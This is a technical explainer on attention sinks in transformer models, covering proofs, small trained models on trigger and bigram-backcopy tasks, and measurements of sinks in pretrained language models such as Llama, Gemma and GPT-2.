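Here $d$ is the model's dimension, $r$ is the number of dimensions the position vectors span, and $B \ge 1$ measures how unevenly they fill those dimensions. The theorem assumes that a single linear map gives the previous position a score of 1 and every other visible position a score of at most $1-\gamma$. The formula for the sink also assumes that the map's singular values add up to at most $r$. The theorem treats the highest-scoring position as getting all of the attention, and it doesn't penalise biases.

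Self-attention requires large weights because copy-paste and dormant tokens must rank the same positions in opposite orders. At position $t$, a copy-paste token must score position $t-1$ above $t$, while a dormant token must score $t$ above $t-1$. Together, these requirements mean that the dormant token's score for a position minus the copy-paste token's score must rise by at least a fixed amount from each position to the next. Over a long sequence this difference becomes very large, which requires very large weights. A sink avoids the problem because dormant tokens can attend to BOS wherever they are.

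Súkeník and colleagues give an explicit family of position vectors with $r = 8$ that meets these conditions. For $d = 11$ and $\kappa = 10$, the limits are as follows.

| Sequence length $T$ | Highest possible cost of the cheapest sink | Lowest possible cost of self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 621 | 576 |
| 125 | 761 | 1,138 |
| 1,000 | 1,955 | 9,200 |
| 8,000 | 6,742 | 73,700 |

At length 64 the limits overlap, so the theorem doesn't determine which pattern is better. From length 125 on, the sink is better, and its advantage grows because its limit rises roughly like $T^{2/3}$ while the other pattern's limit rises like $T$. With real softmax, $\kappa$ would also have to grow like $\log T$.

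Growth was similar in an experiment on single blocks with five tokens of each kind. Beyond length 100, where the dimension of the position vectors stayed fixed, the cost grew like $T^{0.09}$ for sinks and $T^{0.94}$ for self-attention. Making a sequence ten times as long therefore raised the cost of a sink by about 20% and multiplied the cost of self-attention by almost nine.

In a model with more dimensions, the attention penalties fall like $1/\sqrt d$, but the sink's extra penalty in the feedforward network stays the same. Self-attention may then have a lower total penalty than the sink in short sequences if its update is useful. A second theorem shows that the penalty for self-attention rises when the layer must distinguish a dormant token from others that are nearly identical. With a sink, the layer can treat all these tokens alike.

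These theorems compare the solutions with the smallest penalty, and training may not find them. The penalty is also only one part of the training loss, so a self-attention solution that predicts the next token slightly better could still have a lower total loss.

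## Small trained models with one, two and four layers

A single softmax layer needs a sink to reach a small enough worst-case loss on the trigger task. The proofs don't show whether ordinary training reaches such a small loss. To find out, Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 positions, with 16-dimensional token vectors. The 13 content coordinates were drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. Training with the Adam optimiser stopped once the largest error on a batch of 128 sequences was below 0.01.

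### One layer

Ran-Milo averaged the attention weights of a one-layer softmax model over 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8. At every position except the trigger, BOS gets almost all of the attention. The weights hardly vary from one sequence to the next.

The explicit bounds would have allowed much less attention on BOS. The stopping rule uses the ℓ∞ error, which normally means the largest error in any single coordinate. The theorems use the length of the error vector, which would be 0.04 if all 16 coordinates were off by 0.01. At a worst-case loss of 0.04, Theorem E.1 of Súkeník and colleagues does not guarantee any attention on BOS. The tighter bound for softmax scores that ignore position guarantees 53%, compared with 91% at a loss of 0.01.

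The bounds are loose mainly because they allow for a $V$ that shrinks some tokens. If $V$ instead erased BOS and left all other tokens unchanged, every visible token except BOS would have a third coordinate of 1 before the trigger, so the third coordinate of the output would be exactly the attention mass outside BOS. The target for that coordinate is zero, so an error below 0.01 would mean BOS gets more than 99% of the attention. After the trigger, the trigger's weight would appear in the second coordinate instead, and BOS would get more than 98%.

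The attention maps don't show $V$, but the task tightly constrains it. When the trigger is at position 2, the output must match the trigger token, so $V$ has to preserve the direction of every such token without shortening it much. It must therefore multiply all of these tokens by nearly the same factor, which can't be much below 1. So we should expect an accurate layer to have a near-total sink, even though the worst-case bounds are too loose to show it.

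None of this establishes the worst-case loss. A batch of 128 sequences contains only eight or nine triggers at each position, and it almost never contains extreme content. The chance that all 13 content coordinates of a given token are larger than 0.9 in absolute value is $10^{-13}$. A typical content vector has length about 2.1, while the maximum is 3.6. Attention scores depend on content, so the layer could treat these rare tokens differently without this showing up in any batch.

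With ReLU attention and the same settings, the model reached similar accuracy and gave BOS almost no attention at any position. Training with Adam can therefore produce the kind of layer that the earlier construction proved to exist.

### The proof for several layers

Ran-Milo's Theorem 2 concerns a stack of $D$ single-head softmax layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it gives a loss threshold $\eta$. When the loss is below $\eta$, at least one layer has an ordinary token that gives BOS a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over inputs with the trigger at position 3 or later.

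The proof unrolls the stack. Each layer averages vectors and multiplies the result by a matrix, and an average of averages is itself an average. The final output is therefore

$$o_i = \sum_{k\le i}\beta_{ik}\,V x_k, \qquad V = V^{(D)}\cdots V^{(1)},$$

where the combined weights $\beta_{ik}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. They can depend on the input in complicated ways, because the scores in later layers depend on what the earlier layers did.

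At position 2 the combined weight has a simple form. Position 1 never sees position 2, so the content of token 2 can reach the output there only by staying at position 2 in every layer:

$$\beta_{22} = \alpha^{(1)}_{22}\,\alpha^{(2)}_{22}\cdots\alpha^{(D)}_{22}.$$

If no layer has a sink at position 2, each factor is larger than $\varepsilon$ and the product is larger than $\varepsilon^D$. The target is zero and BOS contributes at most $\eta$, so

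$$\|V x_2\| \le \frac{2\eta}{\varepsilon^D}.$$

From here the proof uses the same two-token argument as for one layer.

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constant $2/\varepsilon^D$ is 20 with one layer and 20,000 with four. With four layers and a loss of 0.01, the upper bound on the length of $Vx_2$ is 200, which is too loose to be useful. The constant grows with depth because several weak sinks can have the same effect as one strong sink. If position 2 gives half its attention to BOS in each of four layers, the token's own content has a weight of only 1/16 in the final output.

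The argument about the third coordinate, which gave explicit numbers for one layer, can be adapted to a stack. With a trigger token $t$ at position 2, the output must have a second coordinate of 1 and a third coordinate of 0. The third coordinate of $Vt$ is therefore at most $2\eta/(1-2\eta)$ times the second. Now put an ordinary token $z$ in front of $t$. Both coordinates of the target become 1/2. The second coordinate limits how much of $Vt$ the output can contain, so $t$ can supply almost none of the third, and $z$ has to supply the rest. Keeping track of the errors gives $\|Vz\| \ge \tfrac12 - 4\eta$, exactly as for one layer, and therefore

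$$\alpha^{(1)}_{22}\cdots\alpha^{(D)}_{22} \le \frac{4\eta}{1-8\eta}$$

for every ordinary token at position 2. At least one factor is no larger than the $D$-th root of the right side, which guarantees BOS the following weight in some layer.

| Worst-case loss $\eta$ | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 79% | 54% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 94% | 75% |
| 0.0001 | 99.96% | 98% | 86% |

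This version holds for every input, but it still weakens quickly with depth. Both arguments also establish the sink only at position 2, where a token can attend only to BOS and itself. They do not bound any single layer's attention at positions 3 to 16, which make up most of an attention map.

The theorem does not cover residual connections or multiple heads. A residual connection carries a token's vector past a layer regardless of the attention weights, so the token's influence on the output is no longer a product of those weights. Multiple heads can cancel each other, as in the pair of opposing heads described earlier.

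### Two and four layers in practice

Ran-Milo's deeper models have both of these features, but were trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.001. In a model with two layers and two heads per layer, all four heads have strong sinks at non-trigger positions. No theorem requires this, since the heads could have cancelled each other, so the result is evidence about which solutions training tends to find. However, it comes from a map of one random input, so it doesn't show how much the weights vary.

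The results were more mixed in a model with four layers and four heads per layer. Every layer had at least one head with a strong sink, but head 3 in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention at any position after the first, even though the model's loss was low.

Ran-Milo takes this head as confirmation that Theorem 2 guarantees a sink somewhere in the network but not in every head. The head is consistent with the theorem but can't confirm it, because the theorem doesn't cover models with residual connections or several heads. The map also doesn't show how the model still outputs zero at ordinary positions. The head's value vectors might be tiny there, another head might cancel its output, or earlier layers might already have removed the content.

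ReLU versions of both models had no sinks in any head. Ran-Milo suggests that predicting where sinks appear in softmax models would probably require analyzing how training selects among valid solutions.

### The bigram-backcopy task

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) followed a sink through training on a task that sets no target for the attention output. Each sequence starts with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. The next character is usually drawn from fixed bigram probabilities, the chances of each character following another in a collection of Shakespeare's text. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or the space), the next character instead repeats the one before the trigger, so "h" and then "e" are followed by "h". The model trains on cross-entropy to predict each next character.

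The model has one softmax head and a feedforward network. Training used Adam for 10,000 steps, on batches of 512 sequences with 256 positions each. At a trigger, the trained head attends to the preceding character. At most other characters it attends to BOS, which has the shortest value vector in the sequence.

Guo and colleagues tested what the feedforward network and the attention head each contribute by setting their outputs to zero, one at a time. Without the feedforward network, bigram predictions fell to nearly chance level, while copying stayed much better than chance. Without the head, copying failed and the bigram loss didn't change. So the head doesn't need to add anything at ordinary characters, because the feedforward network already predicts what follows them. This no-op results from a division of labour that the model learned, whereas in the trigger task it is required by a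 target of zero.

### Attention keeps moving after the loss settles

The excess loss on both parts of the task fell almost to zero within the first 1,000 steps, with the bigram part falling first. Attention to BOS started to rise as copying improved. After step 1,000 it continued to rise and the BOS value vector continued to shrink, although almost no excess loss remained. The score gap between BOS and the other positions grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps up to step 10,000, then grew faster, and levelled off around step 100,000.

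This is possible because a small leak of attention has very little effect on the loss. Suppose the feedforward network's predictions are exact, and the head puts a mass of $m$ on positions whose value vectors average to $x$. If BOS contributes nothing, the head adds $mx$ to the logits, and the excess loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x),$$

where the variance is over the entries of $x$, weighted by the true probabilities of the next character. With a variance of 1, a leak of 10% costs 0.005 and a leak of 1% costs 0.00005. On a plot of the loss, both would look like zero.

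The same formula explains the logarithmic growth. When the score gap $r$ is large, the leak is proportional to $e^{-r}$, so the excess loss and its slope are proportional to $e^{-2r}$. Gradient descent with very small steps then raises the gap at a rate proportional to $e^{-2r}$, which gives

$$r(t) = \tfrac12\log t + \text{a bounded term}.$$

Guo and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the BOS value vector is fixed and adds the same amount to every logit. Training 100 times as long raises the score gap by about 2.3, divides the leak by 10 and the excess loss by 100. The squared error in the trigger task is also quadratic in the leak, so a similar estimate applies if only the score gap is still changing. The strength of the sinks in Ran-Milo's maps would then depend partly on when training stopped.

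A second part of the theorem fixes the scores and lets the BOS value vector train. When most of the attention goes to BOS, anything in its value vector affects the prediction at every ordinary character. Training therefore removes nearly everything except a component that adds the same amount to every logit, which does not change the final softmax's output. With 64 characters and a random start, the vector shrinks to about an eighth of its original length.

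A small value vector makes BOS a better place for unneeded attention, and more attention on BOS increases the pressure to shrink its value vector. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. But the theorem covers each effect separately, with the other held fixed. It also assumes that the model already predicts bigrams perfectly and has learned the attention pattern for copying. Súkeník and colleagues note that the theorem therefore covers only the end of training, when some sink behaviour already exists.

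### What training decides

The simplified model also has perfect solutions without a sink. Guo and colleagues show that, for any score gap, the excess loss is zero if the BOS value vector exactly offsets the contribution of the other tokens. If BOS gets 10% of the attention and the other value vectors average to $x$, a BOS value vector of $-9x$ makes the head's output zero.

This works because the simplified model assumes that every sequence contains the same number of each character, so $x$ never changes. In real sequences $x$ varies, so Fesser and colleagues' objection to this kind of cancellation applies. Guo and colleagues found that trained models ended up with a large score gap.

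Súkeník and colleagues' proof that an exact no-op requires a sink also covers the bigram-backcopy task, but they assume that the BOS value vector is zero, which excludes these cancelling solutions.

Whether training produces such a vector depends partly on how the model represents it. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of the simplified model together with its feedforward network. When the BOS value vector was a single list of trainable numbers, it settled at a substantial constant offset instead of going to zero. It shrank, as in the full model, only when they represented it as a trainable matrix times a trainable vector, which is closer to the value and output matrices of a real head. The loss can be low in either case, because the feedforward network can compensate for a constant offset.

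Training also determines which token becomes the sink. When Guo and colleagues removed BOS from the task, trigger characters and delimiters seemed to become sinks, but the first character did not. The simplified model gives trigger characters value vectors of zero, which would make them suitable positions for a no-op. A proof that assumes a BOS token at position 1 can't predict which tokens become sinks without it.

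Replacing softmax with ReLU attention prevented the process from starting. Both parts of the task reached their lowest possible loss after about 200 steps, but the BOS scores didn't rise and the BOS value vector didn't shrink.

In three-layer models trained with Adam, the length of the BOS vector in the residual stream grew linearly throughout training. With plain stochastic gradient descent, this growth disappeared but the attention sinks remained. Guo and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation shrinks the gradient on the vector's length as the vector grows, while Adam rescales small gradients into steps of nearly constant size.

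They also tested where the sink in a deeper model comes from. The model had two attention layers, each followed by a feedforward network, and a third feedforward network at the end. When they set the output of the first attention layer and its feedforward network to zero, the BOS vector lost its unusual length and the sink in the second attention layer disappeared. That sink therefore depended on what the first block had written into the BOS vector, which no bound on the loss would reveal.

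## Attention weights in pretrained language models

Pretraining a language model does not set a target for any single head. The loss measures only the final predictions, and a head's output passes through many later layers before it affects them. To apply the sink proofs to such a head, we would need to know that it should output zero at some positions, that the other tokens' value vectors lie on one side of zero and well away from it, and that the head's error is small. Researchers have gathered evidence on the first two conditions, mostly in different models, but the third is the hardest to establish.

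### Two heads that switch off

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In the paper's example, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head's output is small when it attends to BOS and large when it attends to an apostrophe.

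This resembles the trigger task, except that the head retrieves one token instead of averaging many. Ran-Milo expects the sink proof to carry over almost unchanged to such retrieval tasks and cites the apostrophe head as a similar case, but doesn't determine which tasks qualify.

Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to a variety of tokens on code from GitHub but puts nearly all of its attention on the first token on Wikipedia articles. When they set the head's value vectors to zero, the model's loss rose considerably on code and hardly at all on the articles.

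The small change on the articles could mean that the head's output was already close to zero, or that later layers didn't use it. Value vectors help distinguish these explanations. Guo and colleagues found that the BOS value vector in Llama 3.1-8B is much shorter than the others on average over all layers and heads, and Gu and colleagues found the same for the first token in Llama 3-8B. These averages make a near-zero output plausible for a typical head with a sink, but they come from later Llama models and don't show which explanation is right for this head.

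A short BOS value vector isn't enough for an accurate no-op, because the other tokens also contribute to the output. Suppose BOS gets 80% of the attention, which most people would call a strong sink, and its value vector is a tenth as long as the others. BOS then contributes 8% of the length of an ordinary value vector and the other tokens contribute up to 20%, so the total could reach 28%.

### How common sinks are

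The share of heads with a sink depends heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token gets an average weight above 0.3 in 99% of heads. With a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in only 46% of heads in the closely related Llama 3.1-8B. The two studies also used different texts, but the threshold probably explains most of the gap. Many heads therefore give BOS a large share of their attention without coming near the weight of $1-\varepsilon$ in the theorems.

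Súkeník and colleagues looked for heads that attend to both a sink and the previous token, as in the copy-paste tasks of their proofs. They counted a head if the sink and the previous token together received at least 60% of its attention mass and each received at least 10%. They also counted heads that put at least 40% of their attention mass on the current token.

| Model | Sink plus previous token | Mainly the current token |
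|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 9.5% |

The 6% for GPT-2 comes from the medium-sized version. In Llama, the heads that attend mainly to the current token make up more than a tenth of all heads without a sink, so fewer than 6% of its heads lack a sink at the 40% threshold. The middle column shows that the attention pattern in the proofs is common, but not that these heads output zero when they attend to BOS or that they copy whole token vectors when they attend to the previous token.

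Sinks also form in language models without a BOS token, such as OLMo-7B, where the first token acts as a sink in most heads. Guo and colleagues followed one of OLMo-7B's later layers through training, using a test prompt of two short sentences. The first token and the full stops soon received at least 90% of the attention between them. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of these tokens shrank while the first token's score gap grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as in the small bigram-backcopy model.

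Large score gaps also appear in GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compares scores by position and finds that the scores for the first position extend far beyond the range of all the others.

### Where the geometry falls short of the proofs

The proof that an exact no-op requires a sink assumes, roughly, that the other token vectors all lie on one side of a plane through zero and that the value matrix $V$ does not send any combination of them to zero. Súkeník and colleagues argue that real models meet both conditions. For the first, they rely on the cosine similarities described earlier, which show no other token at an acute angle to BOS in the middle layers.

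Such angles also make sinks easy to produce. Suppose no other token vector has a positive dot product with the BOS vector. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for any group of tokens whose vectors lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin, some query and key matrices make every token in the group score BOS above all other tokens. This result does not show that a head needs a sink.

To prevent cancellation, the value vectors must lie on one side of a plane, and the token vectors' angles don't guarantee this. Let $b$ be the BOS vector and suppose that $Vb = 0$. For any direction $w$ in the output space,

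$$w \cdot Vx = (V^\top w)\cdot x, \qquad \text{and} \qquad (V^\top w)\cdot b = w \cdot Vb = 0.$$

So if some $w$ separates the value vectors from zero, the corresponding direction among the token vectors, $V^\top w$, is orthogonal to $b$. The measured angles only show separation along $b$. For example, let BOS be $(-1, 0)$ and let two other tokens be $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both form an obtuse angle with BOS. If $V$ sets the first coordinate to zero, the BOS value vector is zero and the other two value vectors are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Attention weights of $1/2$ on each of these two tokens then give an output of zero with no attention on BOS.

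The condition on $V$ rules this example out, but a head in a large model can't satisfy it for all inputs. The rank of $V$ is at most the head dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 small, where token vectors have 768 dimensions. Once the token vectors span more than 64 dimensions, $V$ maps some nonzero combination of them to zero.

Súkeník and colleagues tested a weaker version of the condition. They measured the rank of each head's value vectors in contexts as long as the inner dimension of the value matrices. In the middle layers, the ranks were close to the maximum, except in GPT-2 on code with many repeated tokens. If a set of value vectors has full rank, no weighted average of them is exactly zero. But in longer contexts, the value vectors are always linearly dependent. The test also counted any singular value above a thousandth of the largest toward the rank, so a weighted average could still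 be close to zero even in the short contexts.

The separation would be fairly simple to check directly in the apostrophe head. The head is in the first layer and Gemma uses rotary embeddings, so a token has the same value vector wherever it appears. One could use the vocabulary and the head's value matrix to compute the separation for any text.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows what happens when the separation disappears. They fed models 64 copies of a single token.

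| Model | Heads with a sink, normal text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Mistral and Llama do not add position vectors to their tokens. Gu and colleagues prove that in such models, if all the input tokens are identical, their vectors stay identical in every layer. Their value vectors are therefore identical, so each head's output is the same however it distributes its attention. GPT-2 XL adds a different position vector at each position, which keeps the first token distinct.

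### Changing softmax

Gu and colleagues also trained small models with different attention rules. Each model had about 60 million non-embedding parameters and was trained on 5 billion tokens. One rule replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. Another kept softmax but gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero.

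| Attention rule | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The weights in the last row were rescaled to sum to 1 before sinks were counted. The two sigmoid rows differ only in normalisation, so they support Ran-Milo's conclusion that the weights' fixed total causes the sink. The result held in models with 1 billion parameters, where sigmoid attention without normalisation reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

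With the extra key, 73% of heads gave that key an average weight above 0.3, while only 18% of heads in the ordinary model had a sink on the first token. Many heads therefore used the extra key as a no-op when it was available but had no strong sink without it, and its absence barely raised the loss.

Gating keeps softmax and multiplies the head's output by a number that depends on the query. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink when these gates were sparse, meaning often close to zero. Non-linear gates also consistently improved performance.

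The basic bound shows why the sink is no longer needed. Suppose the gate is a single number $\gamma$, the target is zero, BOS has a value vector of zero, and the other value vectors have a separation of $g$. An output error of at most $\varepsilon$ then limits the distractor mass to

$$m \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma g}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $g = 1$, an open gate ($\gamma = 1$) allows a distractor mass of up to 1%, and a gate of 0.05 allows up to 20%. A gate of 0.01 or below leaves the attention weights unconstrained.

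Luo and colleagues tested softmax with 1 added to the denominator, which gives each head a built-in null option. They started from pretrained models, added their second softmax over layers, and used the null option in both softmaxes. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss.

| Model | Ordinary softmax | Softmax with a null option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.98 | 9.00 |
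| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.57 | 9.35 |
| Phi-4 | 11.21 | 11.09 |

The null option barely changed the loss in two models and lowered it by about 0.12 in Qwen. In the attention maps shown, the sink weakened but didn't disappear. One possible reason is that the models had learned to use sinks before the change.

Luo and colleagues also tried a learned sink score, a trainable number that takes up attention without standing for a real token. It raised the modified Llama model's score on a long-context benchmark from 0.500 to 0.597, well below the original model's 0.786. But the second softmax had caused the drop from 0.786 to 0.500, so this comparison provides little evidence about learned sink scores in ordinary transformers.

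### Sinks without very large activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the first token's vector become extremely large after the early layers. These coordinates, called massive activations, help explain how an ordinary first token can take the place of BOS. Most models apply layer normalisation before computing queries, keys and values. The vectors $(1000, 3, -2)$ and $(1000, -1, 4)$ differ by less than 0.01 when each is scaled to length 1. A huge coordinate therefore makes the attention layer's input at the first position almost the same whichever token is there.

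Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3-8B, the key at this position is shorter than other keys. Its scores are high because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

But a sink doesn't require massive activations. In the models with an extra key whose value vector is zero, most heads had a sink on that key and the massive activations disappeared. Guo and colleagues' small models trained without Adam also still had sinks, but no longer had unusually long BOS vectors. Massive activations seem to be one way to give a token a suitable key and a short value vector, so they are unnecessary in a model that already has such a key.

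### The mixing explanation

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks as a way to limit how much information attention layers mix between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers can make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart, and a sink limits this mixing by keeping attention off other tokens.

Their argument uses a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position $i$ after $\ell$ layers. Then

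$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes from } i \text{ to } j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. A route is a sequence of positions, one per layer, along which information could travel. For each step, $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the sum of the attention weights of all the heads, plus an extra term for staying at the same position. A route with two steps of weight 0.2 contributes 0.04 to the sum. If a sink reduces both weights to 0.02, the contribution falls to 0.0004.

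This is only an upper limit on the influence, so large weights don't prove that tokens mix too much. The derivation also leaves out how changing a token alters the attention weights.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed BOS. This shows that the sink limits mixing in the trained model, but removing BOS may also disrupt a model that depends on it. In one of their smaller models, trained with BOS always at position 1, removing BOS eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

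Súkeník and colleagues provide further evidence that mixing matters. They prove, in a simplified model, that denser attention makes tokens more similar if $V$ tends to preserve the differences between them, meaning that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - x_j)\cdot V(x_i - x_j)\big] > 0.$$

If $V$ reverses the differences strongly enough, denser attention has the opposite effect. In the four language models measured, about half the heads met the first condition and few met the second. Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones generally made the tokens more similar, though the effect was small in GPT-2 XL.

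The mixing and no-op explanations are partly compatible, since a head that outputs zero doesn't mix anything, but some observations fit one better than the other.

The effect of **context length** on sinks favours the mixing explanation. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. The models developed almost no sinks with 128-token contexts and many more with longer contexts, although the validation losses were similar. In the trigger task, by contrast, a small loss forces a sink at any length of four or more. The no-op explanation can account for Barbero and colleagues' result if heads in short contexts use other methods, such as attending to the current token. Súkeník and colleagues' comparison suggests that attending to the current token becomes relatively inefficient as contexts grow.

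It is less clear whether sinks become more common as models grow. With a threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with a sink rises from 46% in the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version, as Barbero and colleagues predicted. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families. In models where nearly every head already passes that lower threshold, the share has little room to grow.

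**Heads that attend to the current token** avoid mixing as completely as sinks do, so the need to limit mixing can't by itself explain why sinks are so much more common. Súkeník and colleagues' explanation is that a sink usually needs smaller parameters. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on parameter size raised the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%, though it also raised the loss slightly. But 15% of heads had a sink even with no penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

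In the most direct test, Gu and colleagues repeated the extra-key experiment but gave the sink fixed value vectors of different lengths.

| Length of the extra key's value vector | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

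The extra value vector is the same in every input, so attending to it carries no information between tokens, whatever its length. If sinks served only to block the spread of information, that length shouldn't matter. A no-op requires a short vector, and the heads did stop using the extra key as the vector grew longer. The mixing explanation can partly account for this result, because adding the same long vector to every token also makes the tokens more similar.

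The no-op explanation also fits the apostrophe head and the Llama 2 head better, because it predicts when each head should switch off. A general need to limit mixing doesn't predict that a head will use its sink on prose but not on code.

### Why a low loss doesn't bound one head's error

Softmax models with the same loss can have very different numbers of sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained two versions of a 120-million-parameter model in which tokens could attend only within their own document. One version had no BOS tokens, and the other also let every token attend to a BOS token fixed at position 1. Both reached a loss of 2.67, but 28% of heads had a sink in the first version and 91% in the second.

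To see how much the loss could say about one head, fix the rest of the model and let $o^*$ be the head's best possible output at some position. For an output $o$ close to $o^*$, the excess loss there is approximately

$$E \approx \tfrac12\,(o - o^*)^\top H\,(o - o^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is $\lambda > 0$, then

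$$\|o - o^*\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2E}{\lambda}}.$$

For $E = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, the error is at most 0.045. With the same $E$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the bound is 4.5, which is useless if the value vectors have length 1. If later layers ignore some direction completely, $\lambda$ is zero and the head can add anything in that direction without affecting the loss.

Even a good bound of this kind would measure the error relative to $o^*$, which needn't be zero and depends on the other heads. In the earlier example of two cancelling heads, each head's output at an ordinary position is the best possible given the other's, so both have zero error by this measure, but neither performs a no-op. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, and the loss depends on their combined output.

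Averaging the loss hides errors at rare tokens, as it does at the trigger position. Suppose a head matters only after apostrophes, at one position in 200, and removing the head raises the loss there by 0.4. The average loss rises by only 0.002, less than a tenth of the difference in loss between the softmax and sigmoid models with 1 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues could see what their Llama 2 head does because they measured the loss on code and prose separately.
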